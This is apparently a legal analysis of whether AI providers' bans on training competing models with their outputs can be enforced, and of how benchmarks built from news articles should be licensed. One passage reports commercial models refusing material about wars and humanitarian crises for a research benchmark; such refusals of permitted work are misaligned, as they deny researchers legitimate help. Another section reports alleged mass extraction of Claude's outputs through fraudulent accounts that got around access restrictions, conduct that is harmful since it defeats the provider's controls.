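- In *ML Genius v Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim by a website that transcribes song lyrics. The site accused Google of copying its transcriptions against its terms, but it did not own the lyrics. The court held that the claim tried to enforce a right that belongs to copyright.
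- In *X Corp v Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz v Anthropic*, rejected claims by the company behind the social network X against a firm that scraped public posts. X did not own its users' posts. Alsup held that its terms would remove other people's fair use rights and lock up material that copyright leaves free, such as usernames and likes.

Training on a model's output is less like *Genius* than Henderson and Lemley suggest when they call it "almost exactly the same scenario". Genius tried to stop people from copying, whereas OpenAI lets its customers copy, publish and sell the output and forbids one way of using it. OpenAI's restriction looks more like the licence in *ProCD*, which also restricted a use, and a provider would certainly cite that case.

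Alsup's reasoning is harder for a provider to avoid, because he asked whether the contract frustrated the purposes of copyright law as a whole. But this is one trial judge's decision, and he limited it by distinguishing standard terms that a company imposes on hundreds of millions of people from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate. A university that negotiated its own agreement with a provider may therefore have less protection than a laboratory that accepted the standard terms.

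The question is especially unsettled in the Ninth Circuit, where it matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Henderson and Lemley say the Ninth Circuit has "perhaps" moved away from *ProCD*, but they also cite a 2017 survey that counted it among the courts following that case.

A broad ruling against the providers would also help researchers by weakening the terms with which newspaper websites ban scraping, although the newspapers would keep their copyright in the articles. Providers have reason to want that ruling too, since they collect much of their own training text from websites that prohibit scraping. Henderson and Lemley think providers are reluctant to sue partly because winning a case over their own terms would make it easier for website owners to enforce theirs.

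Section 301 does not apply to claims under other countries' contract law. A European court would apply the law that governs the contract and its own rules on competition and unfair terms, so a group in Berlin or Leeds cannot rely on the American preemption argument.

### Whether the ban follows the dataset

A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so even an enforceable ban may not bind people who download the data. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions on a particular object or piece of software against later owners. Henderson and Lemley see nothing comparable in model outputs, because the provider disclaims ownership of the text and attaches no contract to it.

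A company in Seoul with no Anthropic account could therefore train a chatbot on news summaries written by Claude without breaking any agreement with Anthropic. The answer is less obvious if the company does have an account. OpenAI forbids customers to use "Output" to develop competing models, but its terms for individuals treat "other users' output" separately when assigning ownership, so the ban most naturally covers only what the customer's own account produced. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid accessing its service to build a competing product, and someone who only trains on a downloaded file has not accessed the service for that purpose. A provider could still argue that a customer who had someone else generate the file was evading the ban.

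The provider might sue the company for something other than breach of contract. Mahari and colleagues list unfair competition and misappropriation as possible claims but leave them unresolved. Henderson and Lemley think most such claims would fail because federal law displaces them when the alleged harm is copying, and can do so even if copyright does not protect the copied text. They concede that no court had yet decided whether this holds for machine-generated text. Trade secret law offers little help, because a provider that sends its model's answers to anyone who asks is not keeping them secret.

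The United Kingdom could be an exception, because its law may recognise copyright in computer-generated summaries, though this is unsettled. It is also unsettled whether Anthropic would hold that copyright and keep it when a customer broke the terms. If it did, someone who downloaded the summaries in the UK would face an infringement claim that an American downloader would not.

The restrictions are easier to enforce against the group that published the file, because it accepted the terms. Mahari and colleagues point out that publishing a dataset does not itself compete with OpenAI but foreseeably helps others to do so. Henderson and Lemley lean towards the researchers because providers generally allow customers to share outputs. That argument is weaker against Anthropic, whose commercial terms also forbid supporting someone else's attempt to build a competitor.

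### Competition law

Henderson and Lemley think that, of all AI terms, bans on building competing models are the least likely to survive in court. A company may usually choose its customers, and US courts have rejected claims that a platform must open its data to rivals. Courts are more suspicious when a company deals with others only on condition that they don't compete. In *Crowder v LinkedIn* (2024), a federal judge in California let a lawsuit proceed on the claim that LinkedIn gave better data access to companies that had agreed not to compete with it.

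Some of the bans are also broad. Microsoft's services agreement of July 2024 prohibited using data from its AI services to create or improve "any other AI service", which covers even products that do not compete with Microsoft's.

A provider has a reasonable defence against an antitrust claim. Customers can choose among several large companies or run open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, and a restriction matters less to competition when buyers can easily switch. The provider can also argue that it spent heavily on its model and would have less reason to do so if any rival could copy the results for a few hundred dollars, as Stanford did with Alpaca. Henderson and Lemley see such bans as hypocritical, since the providers trained on other people's text. A judge may find that persuasive, but it doesn't prove an antitrust violation. A researcher who wanted to rely on competition law would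 need evidence about the market, which few university groups could afford to gather.

### Closing accounts and false names

A provider can close an account without going to court. OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, and warned users that it might ban them for trying to extract a model's hidden reasoning.

A provider has less power over a dataset on someone else's website. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to people who were sharing LLaMA's weights without permission, but gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the notices. A notice over model outputs would be even weaker, because the sender has to claim copyright in the material. A newspaper can truthfully claim copyright in its articles, so a dataset of news and generated text is at far greater risk from the newspaper than from the model company.

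Claims over dishonest access are the providers' best legal option because they do not depend on owning the output. Someone who lies to open an account may have committed fraud, and since copyright law does not cover the lie, Section 301 is much less of an obstacle. The federal hacking statute may also apply. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break it merely by misusing access they legitimately have, so training on outputs from one's own account is not hacking. But in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that the company Power Ventures broke the statute by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. Anyone who opens new accounts under false names after a ban is closer to Power Ventures than to an ordinary customer.

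When Henderson and Lemley wrote in late 2024, no provider had asked a court for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms on outputs. The companies had only suspended accounts. They had not gone to court over academic datasets either, though many were openly available on Hugging Face at the time. Alpaca alone had about 100,000 downloads a month there when Mahari and colleagues counted.

The terms have influenced people anyway. In the first audit, non-commercial and academic-only licences covered 61% of the datasets from 2023, up from an average of 20% in earlier years, partly because the audit counted OpenAI's terms as non-commercial. A prominent Google researcher reportedly resigned over concerns that the company had trained its chatbot on ChatGPT's answers. The ban seems to most affect people who take contracts seriously, as BramVanroy complained.

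### The February 2026 accusations

The dispute later spread from university projects to rivalry between the US and China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy Claude's abilities. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

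Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation that the laboratories had violated corporate law, but the passage it quotes from Anthropic refers only to the company's own terms and regional limits. Anthropic's complaint is about who used distillation and how they got access, not about the technique itself. In its announcement, Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says that leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

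According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China, saying that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions and systematically collect its models' outputs. Just Security counts three leading American developers that disclosed such extraction that month. Such a complaint can lead to legislation or sanctions, but it does not settle whether the terms are enforceable. A lawsuit over 24,000 false accounts might not settle that either, since a court could decide it on the deception without ruling on the ban on competing models.

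Unlike a typical research dataset, the alleged collection involved sixteen million exchanges, more than 300 times the size of Alpaca, and accounts that Anthropic says were fraudulent. Anthropic would have to rely on the contract alone against the university group, which would use one account in its own name.

The accusations may also worry a group that used DeepSeek's R1 to write its summaries. Even if DeepSeek trained on output from American companies' models, those companies' contracts are with whoever opened the accounts, so their ban on competing models does not bind a university that runs R1 on its own computers.

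## A news benchmark written by a commercial model: a worked example

A benchmark built from news can contain article text, links, short extracts, model-written questions, model answers and scores. Research groups have recently licensed these materials in very different ways, and some of their reasons are inconsistent with the law or the providers' terms.

### Excerpts and chunks under CC BY

Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, built a benchmark to check, among other things, whether chatbots repeat false claims. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes collecting text from newspapers such as The New York Times, Le Monde and El País, and from Wikipedia, forums and satirical sites. A model wrote questions and reference answers from this text, and people reviewed each question. The public part has 328 factual test items from news and 876 from satire. Giskard released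 it, including excerpts from the collected text, under CC BY 4.0, relying on US fair use and the EU's text and data mining exception.

The mining exception does not cover publishing excerpts. Fair use can excuse publication in the United States, but it gives Giskard no right to license a newspaper's sentences to others. The CC BY label implies that downloaders may republish the excerpts commercially, but only the newspapers can give that permission.

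The news questions carry much less risk. Giskard prompted the model for questions that an expert could answer in a few words without having read the article, so the questions mostly take facts from it.

Using satire is harder to defend, because the "facts" in a story from The Onion are inventions that copyright may protect as fiction. In *Castle Rock v Carol Publishing* (1998), the Second Circuit held that a book of 643 trivia questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld* infringed copyright, since the scriptwriters had made up everything it tested. Giskard could answer that it took very little from each story and that a chatbot test does not replace the stories. That is a decent fair use argument, but it does not help defend the excerpts in Europe.

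Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) were more careful about whole documents in *GeopoliticalQA*. They built 5,525 question-answer pairs from 415 reports by 122 publishers, mostly think tanks, official bodies and humanitarian organisations. They withheld the PDFs because many publishers reserve their rights even over free downloads, but they released the "derived chunks" under CC BY 4.0. These are the passages that software had split the reports into for searching.

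The 55,353 chunks average 1,138 characters. That is about 63 million characters in total, or roughly 150,000 per report, which must be most of the text. The software also recorded each chunk's page and its links to the chunks before and after it. If the released files keep those fields, anyone can reassemble a report with less effort than GDELT's fragments require. The reason for withholding the PDFs applies equally to the chunks, and the team's offer to remove items on request does not replace permission. The question-answer pairs carry less copyright risk, since more than two-thirds of the questions ask for facts.

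By contrast, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) studied how models judge summaries without publishing the summaries or the articles behind them. It used four models to summarise 200 Guardian articles, obtained through the newspaper's free, non-commercial service for developers. To respect the newspaper's licence, it published only links, verdicts and statistics. Copyright law alone would probably have allowed it to publish short summaries in new words. Readers with access to the service can generate fresh summaries, but they cannot check the verdicts on the original ones.

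### A forecasting dataset written from news

A dataset can be useful even if it contains almost nothing a newspaper owns. To train a model to forecast events, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had DeepSeek v3 write three questions for each of about 248,000 articles from Forbes, CNN, Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times. Llama 4 Maverick then discarded invalid questions, chose the best one for each article and rewrote passages that gave away the answer. The final dataset, OpenForesight, contains 52,183 of the 744,963 candidate questions.

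Each record has a question, some background, rules for deciding the answer, the answer itself and a link to the article. The answers are copied verbatim from the articles, but they are usually one to three words long, such as the name of Ukraine's new prime minister, and copyright does not protect a name. Each question left after filtering comes from a different article, so readers cannot piece together a story by combining questions.

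The researchers work at German institutes, so section 60d probably covers their copying. However, they used Common Crawl's news archive, and lawful access to some of its articles is doubtful. They thank the archive for "free access to news articles", which does not give them permission to publish the articles, though their dataset hardly needs that permission.

The models' terms are more of a problem. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B on the questions and released it. Maverick chose the questions and rewrote some of them, so Meta's naming rule for models trained on Llama's output arguably applies. The team also used OpenAI's o4-mini to write the 207 validation questions that guided their design choices. On a strict reading, that could breach OpenAI's ban on using output to develop competing models, although a small forecasting model is a weak competitor to ChatGPT. *OpenForecaster*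 (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2026) lists the project's code under the MIT licence, which doesn't change Meta's or OpenAI's terms.

### Publishing what the models answered

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, avoided third-party text by writing their own 230 requests for advice. They collected 4,134 responses from 18 models to measure how often a model offers comfort instead of the help someone asked for. In early 2026 they reviewed each provider's terms, concluded that all of them allowed redistribution for research, and released the responses under CC BY 4.0.

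Ariel and Laban are right that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally let customers publish outputs, but they say less about what the terms forbid. Their datasheet, like Stanford Alpaca's, answers "No" to the question of whether third parties have imposed restrictions on the data, although all three providers ban training competing models on outputs. Ariel and Laban also treat Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 alike, although only the Llama 3 licence bans using the output to improve other language models. A developer who reads only the CC BY label would not learn about that ban.

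*AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific ideas, takes the opposite view of the same Google terms. It withholds everything that five Gemini models wrote, because of the competing-model clause, and releases only scores and statistics. But the clause restricts building models with the text, and the Gemini API terms don't ban disclosing it. Ariel and Laban's reading is better, and publishing the text lets other people check the scores. Withholding it would make sense for a preview model on Google's cloud platform, where a separate ban on disclosure may apply.

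*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of how search-equipped chatbots cite sources, licensed each component separately. It withheld the web pages crawled for the study, kept Stack Exchange's share-alike licence on the questions taken from there, and released the model responses under CC BY 4.0 after a check of five providers' API terms. Checking general API terms may not be enough, because Google limits the use of answers from its own search feature. Any Gemini responses produced with that feature should have been left out. The study also released "cited-sentence extracts" under CC BY, relying on the providers' terms. If any of those sentences came from the web pages, the providers had no right to license them.

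### An invented benchmark with 150,000 answers

The benchmark in this example is invented. A group collects 10,000 articles from newspaper websites. An OpenAI model writes three questions about each article, each with a short reference answer and the sentence from the article that supports it. Five models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta, answer all 30,000 questions without seeing the articles. The group scores the 150,000 answers as right or wrong. It wants others to be able to test new models and check its scoring.

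The group could be a German university, a UK university or a US company that sells AI software.

| Step | German university | UK university | US company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the articles | Section 60d, even if publishers opt out | Section 29A, if the research is solely non-commercial | Fair use, weaker if its product competes with newspapers |
| Send them to OpenAI | Probably allowed, but untested | Doubtful, because section 29A bars passing copies on | Fair use, subject to its contracts |
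| Show them to reviewers | Allowed while they check the work | Needs the publishers' permission | Probably fair use |
| Publish supporting sentences | Weak basis for a public file | Possibly allowed as quotation | Fair use, with *Meltwater* against it |
| Own the generated questions | Only human contributions | Possibly, under the 1988 statute | Only human contributions |

The second row matters most in practice. The EU directive's recitals let research organisations use private partners' tools for mining, which helps a German university that sends articles to a commercial model. The British exception has no such allowance, and a British court could well regard uploading 10,000 articles to OpenAI as passing copies on. A British university could argue that OpenAI only processes the text on its behalf, but no court there has ruled on this.

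### Articles, links and extracts

To publish the article text, all three groups need permission from each newspaper and from any news agency or freelancer who kept the rights. Moving the server abroad doesn't avoid the problem, because a German newspaper can usually sue in Germany over a file that people can download there. Without permission, a group should leave the text out and attach no licence to it.

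If a newspaper gives permission, the dataset's licence has to match what the newspaper agreed to. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark built on a tax authority's documents, rightly treated the authority's website terms as insufficient and obtained written permission to use the documents for academic research and release the dataset. But the dataset's licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, lets anyone use the data non-commercially, whether or not they are doing research. A short custom licence limited to research would have matched the permission better.

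Links need no permission if they lead to the newspapers' own pages. The group can add each article's date, outlet and fingerprint. In Germany and the UK it may hold a database right in the finished list, while the US company has at most a thin copyright in a creative selection. CC BY 4.0 covers either right, so all three can use that licence.

The supporting sentences are the most tempting part to include because they let readers check an answer quickly. Three 25-word sentences from a 600-word article are 12.5% of it, well within the range of excerpts that the court in *Meltwater* ruled were not fair use. The US company has the weakest position because it is commercial and newspapers sell excerpts to companies. A UK university can try to rely on the British quotation exception, which is not limited to criticism or review but still requires fair dealing and no more text than the purpose needs.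 In Germany, section 60c of the Copyright Act lets non-commercial researchers share up to 15% of a work, but only with a limited circle much like the one in section 60d, so it does not cover a public file.

The group can avoid all this by publishing the position of each sentence, for example characters 1,204 to 1,351, and the fingerprint of the article version it used. Anyone with the same version can find the sentence. If the group decides it must print some sentences, it should mark them as quotations that belong to the newspapers and keep them outside the CC BY licence.

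### Questions, answers and scores

The newspapers have no copyright claim over a question such as "By what margin did the council vote to close the bridge?" They may have one if the model turned a reporter's sentence into a question with nearly the same wording, as Ross's contractor did with Westlaw's headnotes. Someone should compare a sample of the questions with the articles. With three questions per article, the set is unlikely to retell a whole story as long as the reference answers are short.

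The group doesn't need OpenAI's permission to publish the questions either, but OpenAI's ban on using its output to develop competing models still applies. This matters to the two universities only if they train a model on the questions. The US company has more reason to worry, because it may use the benchmark to choose between versions of a chatbot it sells. That is arguably using OpenAI's output to develop a competing model, even if the company never trains on the questions.

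CC BY 4.0 is defensible for the questions in all three countries, because it covers only the rights the group holds. The UK university may hold copyright in the questions themselves, so the licence could give users there permission they would otherwise need.

The 150,000 answers fall under five sets of terms. The group should keep them in five files of 30,000, each with the model's version, collection date and the terms that applied, so that a user worried about one provider can delete that provider's file. It should leave out preview models whose terms ban disclosure and switch off Google's search feature.

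A model can also reproduce an article from memory when the text isn't in the prompt. Asking for answers of at most 20 words makes this less likely, and the group can use software to compare the answers with its private copies of the articles. If OpenAI's review rule applies to datasets, someone would have to read all 30,000 OpenAI answers. A group that checks only a sample should say how large the sample was.

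CC BY 4.0 is defensible for the answers too, if a notice beside it explains that there may be no copyright to license and that the providers' contracts restrict some uses. Without the notice, the label would mislead people in the same way as the label on the Llama 3 responses.

All three groups can publish the scores without anyone's permission, because a right-or-wrong mark contains none of the newspaper's or the model's expression, even if a commercial model did the marking. They can release the scores under CC BY 4.0, or under CC0 if they don't need credit. Readers can compare the five models from the scores alone, but they need the answers to find marking mistakes, so the answers are worth publishing as well.

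### If an open-weight model writes the questions

Solopova and colleagues ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4, on a single graphics processor of their own because commercial services often refused material about wars and humanitarian crises. Those refusals would have biased the benchmark towards milder documents.

This would solve the largest problem for the UK university, since no article leaves its servers. None of the three groups would have to promise a provider that it has the rights it needs in the articles, and a database contract that forbids sending text to third parties would no longer be an obstacle. The US company could use the questions while developing its chatbot if it chose a model with a permissive licence, such as DeepSeek's R1. *AgentIdeaBench* points out that the Gemma Terms of Use and Meta's Llama licence both pass obligations on to later users, so each group has to read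 the licence for the exact version it runs.

The newspapers still own the articles, and a local model can paraphrase their text as closely as a commercial one can. Three of the five answering models are still commercial, so their providers' contracts apply to those models' answers.

Questions written by a local model may be of lower quality. In OpenForesight, only about 40% of the candidate questions passed the first check. At that rate, the invented group would need around 75,000 candidates to get 30,000 usable questions. When Chandak and colleagues used the much more expensive o4-mini, 41% of the starting articles yielded a question in the final set, compared with 25% for DeepSeek before a filter on dates. The use of different newspapers may explain some of that difference. An automatic judge rated 8% of the reference answers in GeopoliticalQA as unfaithful to the reports. A group that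 uses a local model should therefore set aside more time for human checking.

### If the articles are openly licensed

The group could publish the article text if it used the openly licensed news collected in *The Common Pile v0.1*. The paper lists 17 news sites under CC BY, including Global Voices, Meduza and SciDev.Net, and three under CC BY-SA. The collection draws on Open Newswire, a directory of such sites, and keeps each article's title and byline.

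The group could publish the full text of these articles and the supporting sentences in Germany, Britain and the United States. Every record would need the reporter's name, a link, the article's licence and a note of any changes. The group could publish unchanged CC BY-SA articles alongside labels under another licence, but it would have to release any shortened or translated version under CC BY-SA. The group would also be allowed to send the text to OpenAI.

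The group still has to check who applied the licence. The Common Pile warns of "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a work they don't own under an incorrect licence. Its compilers searched Common Crawl for pages with Creative Commons markers, then inspected the 1,000 largest sites by hand. They kept only 537 because they couldn't confirm that the licence covered all the text on the others. A news site can have the same problem if it prints agency stories beside its own. The compilers gathered their data in late 2024, so newer articles on a site may carry different terms.

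Using open articles wouldn't make the whole benchmark acceptable to everyone. The compilers left out text written by language models because it is legally unsettled whether people may put any licence they like on the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. To meet that standard, the invented group would need people to write its 30,000 questions, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

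The choice of outlets also changes what the benchmark measures. Meduza mainly covers Russia, and SciDev.Net covers science in developing countries, so researchers would learn little from these sites about how well models know American local news. This hardly matters for a test of reading comprehension, where the open articles are the better choice. If the group wants to test what models know about events reported in major newspapers, it would do better to publish links and keep the text private.

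### A licence statement for the invented benchmark

The statement below assumes that the articles come from ordinary newspapers and that the group has left out the supporting sentences. It belongs at the top of the dataset's page because many users see only the licence label.

> This release contains no article text. Each record gives only a link, a date, a fingerprint and the position of the supporting sentence. The newspapers and other owners keep their rights in the articles. We license our selection, edits, labels and scores under CC BY 4.0, and our code under the MIT licence. An OpenAI model wrote the questions and reference answers, and five models wrote the remaining answers. We license any rights we hold in that text under CC BY 4.0, but much of it may have no copyright. The file PROVENANCE names the model, version, date and terms for each item. If you have an account with one of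 these model providers, its terms may restrict training a model on the text.
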